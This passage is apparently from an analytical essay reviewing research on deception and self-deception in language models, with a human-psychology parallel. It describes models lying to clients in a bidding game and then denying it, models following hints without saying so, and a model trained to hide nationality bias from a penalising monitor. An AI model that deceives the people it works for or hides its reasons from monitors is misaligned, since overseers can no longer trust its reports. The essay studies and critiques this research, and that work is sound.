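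They called a response "motivated" if the hint made the model switch to the hinted option, "aligned" if the model chose that option even without the hint, and "resistant" if it kept its own answer despite the hint. They used keywords to remove responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint. They then trained probes to predict the category from the model's internal activity just before it wrote its first word.

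When one motivated case and one case from the other two kinds were picked at random, the probes rated the motivated one higher 65 to 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In telling motivated cases from aligned ones, the probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that could read the whole chain of thought. Probes applied at the end of the chain did better than GPT-5-nano, though only slightly for one of the three models.

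So the model's internal activity contains some information about whether it will follow a hint, but an answer can be predictable before it is settled. A teacher who knows which pupils haven't done the reading can often predict who will copy from a neighbour before any of them has decided to. A probe might similarly detect that a model is unsure of the answer and therefore likely to follow a hint. The researchers also had the models always choose the most likely next word, so the prompt determined the eventual answer even where the model needed the reasoning to reach it. A more direct test of whether the answer is already settled is to cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer, as Boppana and colleagues did.

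Mirtaheri and Belkin also used probes to try to identify which option the hint had favoured. In one example, a probe identified it 99 per cent of the time at the start of the reasoning, about as often as chance (25 per cent) in the middle, and 95 per cent of the time near the end. The high starting figure isn't surprising, since the model had just processed the hint. The researchers suggest that the figure rises later because the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. That would be consistent with the hint affecting the answer directly rather than through the written argument. But probes could also identify the hinted option when the model had chosen a different one, so this information needn't have driven the answer, and the researchers did not test whether it did.

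### Do models deceive themselves?

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) claim to have found self-deception in language models. The models played contractors competing for a client's business. In one scenario, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs at least $6,500, so neither can honestly offer what the client wants. After a session, a model reflected on the result and rewrote its own instructions. The model learned from experience, but not through reinforcement learning, because its weights didn't change.

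Before any rewriting, and without explicit permission to lie, the models made at least one false claim to the client in 84 to 94 per cent of single-round sessions. After rewriting, they made false claims more often and won more contracts, with GPT-5's win rate rising from 6 to 48 per cent. It is hard to know how much the rewriting helped, because the client was instructed to choose one of the two bidders, yet the bidders' average starting win rates in single-round sessions add up to only about 10 per cent.

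The evidence for self-deception comes from a further test with three models and ten scenarios. The models judged whether their own statements had been deceptive, and the researchers compared their answers with those of an auditor model that knew the facts. Models that had reflected freely, or with advice to be honest, identified every deception the auditor found. When told that ethics were secondary to victory, Gemini identified 67 per cent of its deceptions and Qwen 70 per cent. Ying and colleagues think these models overlooked what they had done because their safety training conflicted with the goal of winning.

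The four players who used the loophole illustrate that a denial isn't enough to show self-deception. A model told to do whatever it takes to win may treat the self-assessment as part of the contest and lie. It may also classify a statement as salesmanship where the auditor calls it deception. The published examples of rationalisation fit self-deception poorly, because all three models admit to misleading someone and give what we would call excuses in a person. One calls the deception necessary, another says it was following instructions, and the third calls it bluffing.

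It is also hard to tell what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. It kept saying so under ordinary questioning, and they suggest that the prompt had changed its beliefs rather than merely making it lie. But when they gave it more obviously fictional roles, such as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and then told it that it could stop roleplaying, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

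Researchers could try the same with the bidders by telling them that the contest is over and asking again which statements were false. If the models then admitted everything, their denials were probably part of the role. If they still denied making false statements, they might understand deception differently or hold a false belief, and researchers would need another test to tell these apart.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares some research on AI deception with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but her trainers hadn't worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they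 hoped to see.

The bidding experiment has a similar problem, because the models stopped admitting to some of their deceptions only after receiving advice to deceive. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model that does something bad after researchers tell it to may just be following instructions. They also note that some findings sound alarming mainly because of the story around them, and would seem trivial if the model were choosing between desserts.

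Howe and Carroll's experiment holds up better against these criticisms. The racist essay is only an anecdote, but the researchers compared each model with itself at earlier stages of training, and some of their tasks involved harmless choices about when to take a payment.

### When reasoning makes models more honest

Reasoning doesn't always help a model justify bad behaviour. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the person praised a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models recommended either honesty or deception, sometimes straight away and sometimes after writing out their reasoning.

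The models favoured honesty about 80 per cent of the time without reasoning, and more often with it. Longer reasoning generally increased honesty further, although it made little difference for Gemini 3 Flash. People seem to show the opposite pattern. In experiments the researchers cite, time pressure made people more honest.

Yuan and colleagues then tested whether the recommendation could be predicted from the reasoning. They took equal numbers of honest and deceptive cases from one model, cut off the text before it revealed the decision, and had another model predict how each would end. It correctly predicted about 97 per cent of the honest endings but only 53 per cent of the deceptive ones, which the researchers describe as no better than chance.

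That description understates how informative the reasoning is. Given 100 deceptive and 100 honest endings, the predictor would call 56 deceptive, 53 of them correctly, so a prediction of deception would be right about 95 per cent of the time. The predictor seems to predict honesty unless the text clearly points to deception. Still, it missed nearly half of the deceptive endings, even with about 1,000 words of reasoning before them.

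The researchers think reasoning increases honesty partly because deceptive answers are less stable. Rewording the question, generating a new response or adding noise inside the model changed deceptive answers more often than honest ones. Part of this difference could arise simply from honest answers being more common. If a model chose its answers at random and was honest 80 per cent of the time on every dilemma, generating a new response would change 80 per cent of its deceptive answers and only 20 per cent of its honest ones.

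These findings are compatible with Howe and Carroll's if reasoning tends to move a model towards whatever its training favoured. The models that became more honest had gone through their developers' usual training, whereas Howe and Carroll had deliberately rewarded the wrong answers. Giving the dilemmas to Howe and Carroll's models before and after training would test this explanation. Yuan and colleagues also measured only whether models recommended honesty, which is easier than practising it.

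### How close is the human parallel?

Trivers and Kurzban argue that people stay unaware of their real reasons because this helped their ancestors. A model would match this pattern if its output followed the reward, its explanation left this out, and training had favoured the omission because it increased the reward.

| | Does the output follow the reward? | Does the explanation leave this out? | Did the omission pay? |
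|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and Carroll | Yes | In the published examples | Not on the choice tasks |
| Mirtaheri and Belkin | Not tested, as they used hints | Yes, because they selected such cases | Not tested |
| Ying and colleagues | Partly, though without reinforcement learning | Often not, as many models admitted deceiving | Not tested |

Howe and Carroll provide good evidence that reward shaped the output. In their examples, the reasons in the model's output are also reasons other than the training, but they rated how distorted the reasoning was, not how often it mentioned training. A small model may have no information about its training to mention, in which case the omission would be closer to the shoppers' failure to mention the position of the stockings than to concealment.

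On the choice tasks, the omission earned no extra reward, because a response that openly recommended the risky option "because this scores well" would have earned the same 1 as a response with an excuse. The principles weren't in the training prompts, so no response could have been rewarded for explaining them away. The rationalisation looks more like a by-product, as Mercier thinks human biases are. Training gave the model a strong tendency towards one answer, the test prompt required it to discuss principles that favoured the other, and it produced text that connected its answer to those principles.

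Training can reward a model for leaving out its reasons if stating them is penalised. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that Farquhar and others trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of the model, which made the decisions. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically without saying that nationality was the reason.

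This is the closest match, although the researchers built the penalty into the experiment, and summarising someone's application isn't the same as explaining one's own reasoning. Smith and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to write more harshly about some nationalities without planning to hide anything. Whether the model planned to hide anything matters for deciding whether to call this strategic deception, but it matters less for the comparison with people, because natural selection could also have favoured a useful blind spot without anyone planning it.

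Howe and Carroll cite similar evidence from chains of thought. Bowen Baker and colleagues found that models can learn to obscure their reasoning when training penalises what it contains.

OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it hides the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning. This removes the most direct way for training to favour omission, because a grader that can't see the reasoning can't reward a model for leaving something out of it. Hiding the reasoning doesn't prevent it from being slanted, since the developer in the investment example never read the arguments either. And because the grader still sees the final answer, it may give higher scores to answers that leave out an awkward reason, in which case the model may learn to leave that reason out of its chain of thought too.
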